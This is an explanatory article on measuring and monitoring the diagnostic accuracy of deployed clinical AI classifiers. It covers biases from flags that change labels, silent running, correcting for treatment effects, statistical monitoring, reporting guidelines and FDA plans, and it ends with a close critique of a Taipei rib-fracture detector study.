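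The bias can also be upward. Suppose doctors withhold a treatment from flagged patients because they expect it to fail, and events in that group rise from 800 to 1,200. Apparent sensitivity would be 85.7% and PPV 20.9%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can harm patients in this way and still discriminate well after deployment, so a high accuracy figure is not evidence that patients are better off.

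### Flags that prompt tests

A flag can also affect who gets a diagnosis. If alerts led doctors to diagnose 90% of the flagged positives but only 50% of the unflagged ones, apparent sensitivity would be 720/820, or 87.8%.

A randomised trial in Taiwan shows this happening. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which tested an algorithm that uses ECGs to look for weak pumping of the heart. The algorithm flagged 629 hospital patients whose doctors received an alert and 583 whose doctors did not. Within 30 days, doctors had newly diagnosed the condition in 13.0% of the first group and 8.9% of the second.

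A hospital that counted undiagnosed patients as healthy would therefore get different PPVs for the same algorithm with and without alerts. The published percentages also imply that flagged patients made up about 80% of all new diagnoses with alerts and about 70% without them, so apparent sensitivity would differ too.

Doctors ordered an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, for 37% of flagged patients in the alert group and 43% in the group without alerts. But 34.2% of the scans in the alert group found the condition, compared with 20.2% in the other group. Doctors who received alerts seem to have chosen better candidates for scans, perhaps because they consulted cardiologists more often. A hospital that monitored only the number of tests would have missed this change.

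*Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* reports that in EAGLE, an earlier American trial, doctors who saw the output directed more of their echocardiograms to flagged patients, while the total number stayed similar. Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, pooled these two trials with one from Nigeria and found 36% more new diagnoses when doctors received the output (95% interval 12% to 64%). The Nigerian trial is weaker evidence about alerts because its protocol gave everyone in the intervention group an echocardiogram.

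### Comparing the current classifier with a replacement

If the current classifier influenced which cases have labels, those cases cannot be used to compare it fairly with its replacement. *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence* (Kragh and Karstoft, 2021) shows why by simulating fertility treatment, where only the embryos that a clinic transfers have a known outcome.

They simulated 1,000 embryos and two scoring models, each with an area under the curve of 0.76. The clinic transferred every embryo that the current model scored above 0.5. Among those embryos, the results were:

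| Correlation between the models' scores | Current model | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The current model had already removed the embryos that it scored low, so its scores for the remaining embryos covered only a narrow range. The replacement's scores could still cover their full range. This gave the replacement a false advantage, which was largest when the two models had the least in common.

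With a diagnostic classifier, the direction of the bias depends on the measure. Suppose the hospital compares the invented classifier with a replacement that is equally accurate but makes unrelated errors, using only the 5,750 cases that the invented classifier flagged. The replacement looks better on specificity, because it correctly leaves 95% of the 4,950 false alarms unflagged, while the invented classifier gets all of them wrong. It looks worse on sensitivity, because it detects only 640 of the 800 positives and the invented classifier detects them all.

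Kragh and Karstoft conclude that only a randomised trial gives a fair comparison. That is reasonable in their case, because nobody can learn the outcome of an embryo that was never transferred. For a condition that experts can confirm from stored data, a random sample of all cases is enough to compare accuracy.

Comparing the effects on patients is harder. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) tries to predict the effects of an untested model from trials of earlier ones, which requires additional assumptions. One is that patients do at least as well when a correct prediction comes from a more accurate model, because doctors trust that model more.

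### Running the classifier silently

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the classifier processes live cases but the doctors treating the patients don't see its output, so it cannot affect their reports, treatments or tests. The British evaluation in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* began with a silent run, partly to avoid any risk to patients. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run covering 1,052 admissions at a children's hospital.

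The Canadian platform described by Kadoury and colleagues requires silent validation before clinicians can see a model's output, and again if monitoring reveals a fairness problem. However, a review cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found inconsistent terminology and no formal guidance for silent trials.

The main drawback is that patients get no benefit from the classifier during the silent period. The estimate can also become outdated. If a hospital silently tests a replacement while doctors still see the current classifier's output, the current classifier still influences the labels. For example, if radiologists have dismissed 100 of the diseased cases it missed, any of those that the replacement detects will count as false alarms.

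### Re-reading cases and withholding outputs

Once the classifier is in use, the hospital can ask experts to re-read a random sample of cases without seeing the classifier's output or any report it influenced. This prevents both incorporation bias and bias from selective testing, provided that the stored data show the condition. However, it takes a lot of the experts' time. In the invented cohort, they would have to review about 4,400 unflagged cases, in addition to the flagged ones, to estimate sensitivity to within 10 percentage points, and the hospital would have to repeat the exercise each period.

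Re-reading does not help when the label is a future event, because experts cannot see what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. The hospital could instead withhold the classifier's output for a random 10% of patients. In the invented cohort, that is 10,000 patients, of whom about 100 would have the event, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about 8 percentage points. But the classifier would flag 80 of those 100, and if treatment prevents half of such events, showing clinicians the output could have prevented about 40 of them.

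Ansari and colleagues note that withholding outputs becomes harder to justify once the classifier is part of standard care. It can still be easy to organise. Tsai and colleagues assigned patients to groups by medical record number, and the ethics board accepted consent from doctors instead of patients. But withholding the output does not ensure that everyone is tested. In that trial's control group, fewer than half of the patients flagged by the classifier had an echocardiogram.

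Another option is to withhold the treatment instead of the output. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, discuss programmes that try to prevent readmission, for example by telephoning patients after discharge. Pausing such a programme would allow an unbiased evaluation but could leave its staff without work. In a randomised trial, staff still treat some of the patients, and the untreated group gives an unbiased estimate.

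They also used the treated group, weighting its patients by their estimated risk without treatment and the estimated effect of treatment. In their experiments, this was better at identifying the more accurate of two models than using the untreated group alone. A hospital could get more information from the same trial this way, although the weights depend on estimates that may be wrong.

### Adjusting for the effects of treatment

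If withholding is unacceptable, analysts can estimate how many events treatment prevented and add them back. In terms of counts, the formula that Ansari and colleagues derive for sensitivity is:

sensitivity = 1 − events among unflagged patients / (observed events + prevented events)

For the invented cohort, the estimated sensitivity is 1 − 200/(600 + 400), or 80%. Analysts calculate the number of prevented events, here 400, from the estimated effect of the treatment and the change in how many patients receive it. If they estimated 200 prevented events instead, they would get a sensitivity of 75% and a PPV of 10.4%. If they estimated 800, they would get 85.7% and 20.9%.

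To estimate the treatment's effect from ordinary records, analysts need data on everything that influenced both who was treated and who had the event, and they cannot test whether they have it all. The method also assumes that the classifier affects care only through its flags, which would be wrong if doctors stopped treating some patients because the classifier had not flagged them. The corrected estimates closely matched the true values in simulations. However, real doctors often base treatment on risk factors that only they can see, and the simulated doctors never did.

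Analysts can also weight patients by their estimated chance of receiving the treatment they got. This requires both treated and untreated patients of every kind, as Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. This condition is more likely to fail when the algorithm is more accurate, because doctors may treat almost everyone it flags.

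### Why apparent accuracy changes between periods

Even when the classifier has no influence on the labels, a change in apparent accuracy can have several causes. Suppose a hospital uses the language-model label, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and prevalence in the first quarter is 2%. Apparent sensitivity is 53.6%. In the second quarter it falls to about 41%, for which there are at least three possible explanations:

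| Second quarter | Apparent sensitivity | Cases flagged | Cases labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 53.6% | 6.50% | 2.78% |
| Prevalence falls to 1% | 40.7% | 5.75% | 1.89% |
| Classifier's sensitivity falls to 60% | 40.6% | 6.10% | 2.78% |
| Label's specificity falls to 98% | 40.9% | 6.50% | 3.76% |

The classifier has become less accurate in only one of these rows. The last two columns need no expert review, and in this example they are enough to identify the cause. In practice, several things may change at once, so these columns can suggest a cause but not prove it.

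Dolin and colleagues distinguish a change in how common the condition is ("label shift") from a change in the relationship between the inputs and the labels ("concept drift"). They suggest testing for label shift first and, if there is none, testing for concept drift. Separating the two when both occur requires enough labelled cases with and without the condition. These tests alone cannot show whether the disease looks different or the labels have changed, and Dolin and colleagues leave changes in the meaning of labels to future work.

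A change in sampling can also look like a change in accuracy. Doctors might start using the classifier mainly for patients who are hard to diagnose, or reviewers might start choosing more cases from one site. The hospital should keep the same sampling plan, apply the correct weights each time and check whether the mix of patients has changed.

*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) reports that fracture-detection software had a sensitivity of 87.8% in November 2023, before radiologists could see its output, and 93.5% in February 2024, when they could. The paper suggests that the software became more effective in routine use, but the change is hard to explain.

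But letting radiologists see the output cannot improve the software's own detection, and the paper names only one software version. The February fractures may have been easier to detect, although the patients' age and sex were similar. The labels may also have changed, because an expert reviewed the cases where the software and the radiologist's report disagreed, and in February the software could have influenced the reports. Running the software on both sets of images again, and having masked experts label them in random order, would help to tell these explanations apart.

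### Delayed labels and changed labels

Recent cases often have incomplete labels. Suppose the classifier flags 800 of a quarter's 1,000 positive cases and misses 200. Tests confirm the flagged cases within a week, but only 40% of the missed ones are diagnosed within three months. Sensitivity for the latest quarter would then appear to be 800/880, or 90.9%, and would fall towards 80% as the rest were diagnosed. The hospital should therefore compare quarters after the same length of follow-up, such as six months after each scan.

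The patient's health may also change before a late reference test. Kadoury and colleagues discuss a model that estimates the heart's pumping function from X-ray video. It performed worse when the echocardiogram used to check it took place more than two days after the video, possibly because the patient's heart had changed in the meantime.

Hospitals also change how they produce labels when they adopt new billing rules or update the language model that reads reports. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) warns that such labels are another source of uncertainty, so monitoring should cover the labelling process as well as the classifier.

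To check whether the language model's labeling has changed, the hospital can have it relabel a fixed set of reports each quarter whose correct labels are known. If 2,000 of the reports are for patients without the condition, a fall in specificity from 99% to 98% would raise the number of false positives from about 20 to about 40. A change in the patients cannot explain the difference, because the reports are the same. After an update, the hospital can use the new model to relabel reports from earlier quarters, so that all periods have comparable labels. When the rules for billing codes change, staff can code a sample of cases under both the old and new rules.

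The hospital can also rerun the classifier on a fixed set of images. If the outputs change, something in the software has changed. But a fixed set will not reveal problems caused by a new scanner or a new style of report, so the hospital still needs fresh random samples.

### Testing repeatedly

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should treat monitoring as a series of statistical tests with known error rates. Before looking at the results, the hospital chooses the largest drop in accuracy it would tolerate. It then tests whether the actual drop is larger:

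- **Null hypothesis:** earlier accuracy − current accuracy ≤ tolerated drop
- **Alternative:** earlier accuracy − current accuracy > tolerated drop

They also describe a simpler test of whether current accuracy is below a fixed minimum.

Small changes in sensitivity are hard to detect when the condition is rare. Suppose the hospital tolerates a drop of 5 points from 80%, accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real problem. It needs about 110 positives in each period to detect a fall to 60%, which means 11,000 random reviews at 1% prevalence. Detecting a fall to 70% takes about 900 positives, or some 90,000 reviews.

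A small review will often miss even a serious decline, so finding no significant drop with this test is weak evidence that accuracy has held up, although Dolin and colleagues describe the test as particularly useful for demonstrating sustained performance. A hospital that wants to show that accuracy has held up should reverse the hypotheses and try to reject the claim that the drop exceeds 5 points.

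Repeated tests also produce more false alarms. If a hospital ran 12 independent monthly tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the year would be 46%. Testing many patient groups separately increases this chance further. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among all the planned tests, but this makes real declines harder to detect.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart combines evidence over time instead of starting again each month. To check that sensitivity is at least 75%, the hospital could add 0.75 to a running total for each positive case the classifier missed and subtract 0.25 for each one it flagged, resetting the total to zero whenever it became negative. At a sensitivity of 75%, these steps average zero. At 60%, they average 0.15, so the total tends to rise. The hospital raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, chosen to keep the probability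 of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period at a set level.

The chart still needs suitable data. In simulations of a readmission model, Feng and colleagues set the chance of a false alarm at 10% over 4,000 time points. A chart that ignored the effects of treatment was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm, partly because apparent PPV had already fallen when the model went into use, but in other simulations it was among the slowest. Randomising treatment sped up detection when the model became less accurate for patients who had a follow-up appointment. It slowed detection when accuracy fell for patients without one, because randomisation left fewer patients in that group.

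*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) also warns that doctors' excessive trust in a model may delay detection of a decline in its performance. These charts can signal that performance has changed but not by how much, as Ansari and colleagues point out. After an alarm, the hospital therefore needs a new accuracy estimate, preferably from a masked review of a random sample.

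## Reporting an estimate and judging a published one

A published sensitivity of 80% could come from almost any of the designs described so far, sound or unsound, so a reader needs to know how the investigators obtained it.

### What a report should contain

Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, extended the STARD 2015 guideline to AI. More than 240 people took part in the consensus process, and 18 of the items are new or modified. These parts of the STARD-AI checklist matter most for monitoring data:

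| What to report | Items | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility, setting, dates and threshold | 7, 9, 15c | An estimate for the wrong population or a threshold chosen afterwards |
| How cases entered the study, with a flow diagram | 10, 24 | Selective verification |
| Who labelled the data, and the reference standard | 12, 16 | Weak or shared labels |
| Whether labellers saw the classifier's output | 17b | Incorporation bias |
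| Indeterminate and missing results | 19, 20 | Loss of hard cases |
| Severity, alternative diagnoses and representativeness | 26, 28 | An unusual case mix |
| Delay and treatment between output and label | 27 | Changed outcomes |
| Full cross-tabulation, and estimates with intervals | 30, 31 | Arithmetic errors and small numbers |

The flow diagram should start with every case in the log, not with the cases that someone reviewed. Suppose the hospital with the invented cohort samples both flagged and unflagged cases:

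| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| In the log | 5,750 | 94,250 |
| Randomly selected | 575 | 4,400 |
| Chance of selection | 10% | 4.7% |
| Image missing | 5 | 40 |
| Panel could not decide | 10 | 60 |
| Verified | 560 | 4,300 |
| Condition found | 78 | 9 |

Weighting the verified cases gives a sensitivity of 80%, but the panel found only nine misses and could not decide on 60 other unflagged cases. Depending on how many of those 60 have the condition, sensitivity could be anywhere from 35% to 82%, which a reader could not tell from the 80% alone. This range does not allow for sampling error or the missing images.

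The STARD-AI checklist includes whether the series was consecutive, random or a convenience sample (item 10), but it doesn't explicitly include each group's probability of selection, and readers can't check the weights without it. It also doesn't explicitly include the labels' error rates or an interval that allows for them.

That last omission can be serious. When the hospital compares the classifier with the language-model label, apparent sensitivity is 40.7%, with an ordinary 95% interval of about 38% to 43%, far below the true value of 80%. Suppose the hospital had also checked the label on 2,000 cases without the condition and found 20 false positives. The interval for the label's specificity would run from 98.5% to 99.4%. If the errors are independent, that uncertainty alone would give an interval of 57% to 100% for the corrected sensitivity, which is much wider but includes the true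 value. Sampling error in the cohort would widen it further.

### Judging risk of bias with QUADAS-3

A study can report everything and still be badly biased. Reviewers assess bias with QUADAS, a structured set of questions about diagnostic accuracy studies. The University of Bristol, which hosts the tool, recommends QUADAS-3, published in February 2026.

The reviewers first describe an ideal trial for their question, then compare the real study with it. For the invented hospital, the ideal trial might include every eligible case, fix the threshold in advance and apply a gold standard to everyone, with assessors who have not seen the classifier's output. QUADAS-3 covers four domains: participants, index test, target condition and analysis. According to *Quadas-3* (2026), the analysis domain replaces one called "Flow and Timing".

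Reviewers now judge each estimate in a study separately rather than the study as a whole. This suits monitoring data, because a hospital that verifies every flagged case but only a few hand-picked unflagged ones may get a reliable estimate of PPV and a useless estimate of sensitivity.

In an early application of QUADAS-3, *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma* assessed 28 accuracy estimates for a stain that detects a mutation in bowel cancer. It judged 20 at high risk of bias because of how the studies chose participants, and 11 because of the analysis. The main concerns included selective verification, the exclusion of equivocal results and incomplete reporting of participant flow. These were not AI studies, but *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI* (2024) is a protocol for developing a separate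 version for AI, QUADAS-AI.

### What the FDA has asked for and issued

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how people measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It noted that developers evaluate many devices mainly through retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". Its questions fell into six groups:

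- performance measures and the period they cover
- monitoring methods, including the balance between expert review and automation
- data sources and their quality
- what should trigger a closer investigation, and how to respond
- how users affect performance
- other practices, barriers and incentives

The document was explicitly neither draft nor final guidance, and comments on it closed on 1 December 2025. Its questions covered data quality in general, but not how to verify unflagged cases or correct for wrong labels. Many hospitals had not yet reached the stage where these problems arise. In a 2022 survey cited by Chow and colleagues, 58% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's diagnostic accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

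The FDA has since issued more plans than rules. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime, including monitoring after deployment. In April 2026, the head of its device centre said staff were still working through comments on the draft (MedTech Dive, 2026). The same report describes two changes at the start of 2026 that exempted some wellness features and decision-support tools from device regulation.

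In August, the FDA (2026) again asked about monitoring, in a discussion paper on generative AI devices. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments. The lifecycle guidance was still a draft in October, when the agency made finalising it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

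The most concrete step is in data collection. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the FDA has hired ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, to build a national surveillance system for clinical AI. Hospitals can join its advisory group until March 2027, and the project will analyse more than 12 months of data for public dashboards. The dashboards will be able to show accuracy only if the hospitals verify some unflagged cases.

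### A rib-fracture detector in Taipei

In *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) evaluated a classifier at a trauma centre in Taipei by comparing its output with labels that a rule-based program had extracted from the radiologists' reports. The classifier was meant to analyse all 23,251 chest and rib X-ray studies from the emergency department between 1 April and 2 July 2023.

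The design avoids several serious problems. The classifier ran silently, and the investigators used all the emergency radiographs instead of a convenience sample. The radiographs had reports whether or not the classifier flagged them.

| | Report positive | Report negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 431 | 1,357 | 1,788 |
| Unflagged | 148 | 18,972 | 19,120 |
| Total | 579 | 20,329 | 20,908 |

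Huang and colleagues report a sensitivity of 74.5% (95% interval 70.8% to 78.0%) and a specificity of 93.3%, close to what these counts imply. But the counts total 20,908, the number of patient visits, while they describe an analysis of 23,251 studies. They also report 589 fracture cases, ten more than in the table. These discrepancies barely affect the percentages, but they make it unclear what counted as a case.

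### Why sensitivity was lower than in the hold-out test

Before deployment, the classifier detected 230 of 257 fracture-positive cases in a hold-out test, a sensitivity of 89.5%. The 15-point fall after deployment is too large to be chance. The two figures are hard to compare, though the fall could mean that the classifier performed badly on real emergency patients.

The hold-out counts are inconsistent. The set had 262 radiographs, so if 257 showed fractures, only five did not, yet Huang and colleagues report eight false positives. They may have mixed counts of radiographs with counts of studies, but they don't explain the difference. Either way, a set made up almost entirely of fractures provides very little information about specificity, and its PPV of 96.6% does not apply to an emergency department where reports mention a fracture in 2.8% of visits.

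The hold-out fractures may also have been easier to find. Experts marked 724 fractures on the 262 radiographs, and the classifier located 680 of them. If the same threshold applied throughout, the 27 radiographs it missed contained at most 44 fractures, an average of no more than 1.6 each, while those it flagged averaged about three. Patients with a single fracture would then be the hardest to detect, and they may be more common in routine practice. Huang and colleagues add that they split their development data by image instead of by patient, so similar images of the same patient may have inflated the early results.

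The threshold is uncertain. Huang and colleagues place the deployed threshold at about one false positive per image. At that point on the hold-out curve, the classifier located 77% of fractures. The 680 successes are 94% of the total, with 55 false positives, or 0.2 per image. Accepting more false positives should not reduce the number of fractures found, so the two results cannot both lie on the same curve.

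A hardware failure stopped the system from processing studies for 14 days, during which 3,610 studies arrived. Huang and colleagues kept them in the accuracy analysis because the radiology reports were available, but an accuracy analysis also needs the classifier's output. They do not say whether they ran the classifier on these studies later. If they had counted the studies as unflagged, about 90 of the 579 positives would be misses only because the system was down, and sensitivity in the remaining cases would be about 88%, close to the hold-out figure. This is only a possibility, but they could have ruled it out by stating how they counted these studies.

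### Labels taken from the reports

To check the text-mining program, two emergency physicians read 200 reports without seeing its labels or the classifier's results:

| Program's label | Physicians: fracture | Physicians: no fracture | Physicians: ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 95 | 2 | 1 |
| No fracture | 3 | 90 | 2 |
| Ambiguous | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Huang and colleagues report agreement on 193 of the 200 reports, but their table shows 189. They describe the reports as a random sample, but 99 mention a fracture, compared with about six expected in a random sample of 200 from the deployment. According to the table's caption, the reports came from the retrospective dataset, so the check probably used reports from the development period, when about half the collected images showed fractures.

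The program wrongly labelled two of 94 negative reports as positive, or 2.1%. At that rate, it would produce about 440 false positives in the deployment, and roughly three-quarters of its 579 fracture labels would be wrong. However, the exact 95% interval for two in 94 runs from 0.26% to 7.5%. At the lower limit, only about 9% of the fracture labels would be wrong. At the upper limit, false positives would outnumber all the fracture labels, which is impossible.

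The classifier's own results help to narrow this down. The table applies the correction for known label error rates, which assumes that the classifier and the text-mining program make unrelated errors:

| Program's false-positive rate | Positive labels that are wrong | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 74% |
| 0.26% | 9% | 81% |
| 0.5% | 18% | 89% |
| 1% | 35% | 112% |
| 2.1% | 76% | 293% |

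The last two rows are impossible if the program's errors are independent of the classifier's. If three-quarters of the positive labels were wrong, even a perfect detector of real fractures would flag only about 29% of the labelled positives, and this classifier flagged 74%. So either the program was more accurate in deployment than two errors in 94 suggest, or it and the classifier tended to produce false positives on the same cases. Such shared errors could occur if radiologists hedged about suspicious-looking ribs and the program labelled those reports as fractures. Under independence, at most about 27% of the positive labels can be wrong, and the classifier's sensitivity could still be well above 74.5%.

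Huang and colleagues also do not say how they classified ambiguous reports. The program labelled seven of the 200 reports ambiguous. The same share of the deployment would be about 730 visits, more than all the labelled fractures, but the published matrix has no category for them.

They acknowledge the label noise but expect the large sample to reduce its effect. A larger sample only narrows the interval around the same wrong value. The published interval of 70.8% to 78.0% accounts only for sampling error.

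### Eleven disagreements

The 11 cases that Huang and colleagues checked against CT were all ones in which the classifier had flagged a fracture that the report did not mention. CT confirmed seven of the fractures.

Seven of the 11 apparent false alarms were real fractures, but this does not show how many of the rest were. The investigators chose the 11 from 1,357 such cases because they were clinically relevant and had a CT scan available, and they call the selection illustrative. Counting the seven as true positives would raise sensitivity by only 0.3 points. Applying the same proportion to all 1,357 would raise it to about 90%, but nothing justifies treating the 11 as typical.

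The larger problem is that the review could only raise the classifier's measured performance. Like discrepant analysis, it left out the cases that were negative on both the classifier and the report, and it also left out the 148 apparent misses. Huang and colleagues conclude that reports probably understate the classifier's performance. That may be true of its PPV, but reports could either understate or overstate its sensitivity.

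The paper cites evidence that radiologists may miss up to half of rib fractures in busy departments. Suppose they missed half here, and that the 579 labels are all correct. Then another 579 fractures went unreported. If the classifier flagged 90% of these, its true sensitivity would be 82%. If it flagged only 30%, perhaps because they were too faint for both the classifier and the radiologists to detect reliably, its sensitivity would be 52%. We cannot tell from eleven flagged cases which of these is closer to the truth.

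### What the study supports and what would settle the rest

The results are best read as agreement with text-mined reports, about 74% positive and 93% negative, subject to the doubt about the outage. They also indicate the workload: the classifier would have raised about 19 flags a day, and for about 15 of them the report would not have mentioned a fracture. The negative predictive value was 99.2%, but it would have been 97.2% against the same labels for a program that never flagged anyone.

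The investigators could resolve some of the doubts with little work. They could state how they handled the outage, run the classifier on the stored images if necessary, and publish the complete hold-out matrix. They could also read all 579 positive reports by hand, which would take less than ten hours at a minute each, and replace the guess about false-positive labels with a count. Reading a random sample of the negative reports, including any that the program classed as ambiguous, would let them estimate how many reported fractures the program missed.

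Finding the fractures that radiologists missed would take more work. A masked panel could re-read radiographs from all four cells of the matrix. The last two columns here are invented, to show how the calculation would go:

| Classifier | Report | Visits | To review | Fractures found | Estimated fractures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Positive | 431 | 431 | 400 | 400 |
| Flagged | Negative | 1,357 | 400 | 80 | 271 |
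| Unflagged | Positive | 148 | 148 | 140 | 140 |
| Unflagged | Negative | 18,972 | 2,000 | 20 | 190 |

With these results, sensitivity would be 671/1,001, or 67%, give or take about 5 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty would come from the 20 fractures in the bottom row, which the published study never examined.

The investigators could look for fractures that do not show on an X-ray by reviewing every patient who had a chest CT during the same visit, regardless of the classifier's result and the report's findings. But doctors probably ordered CT mainly for the more serious injuries, so the resulting sensitivity might not apply to a patient with one cracked rib.
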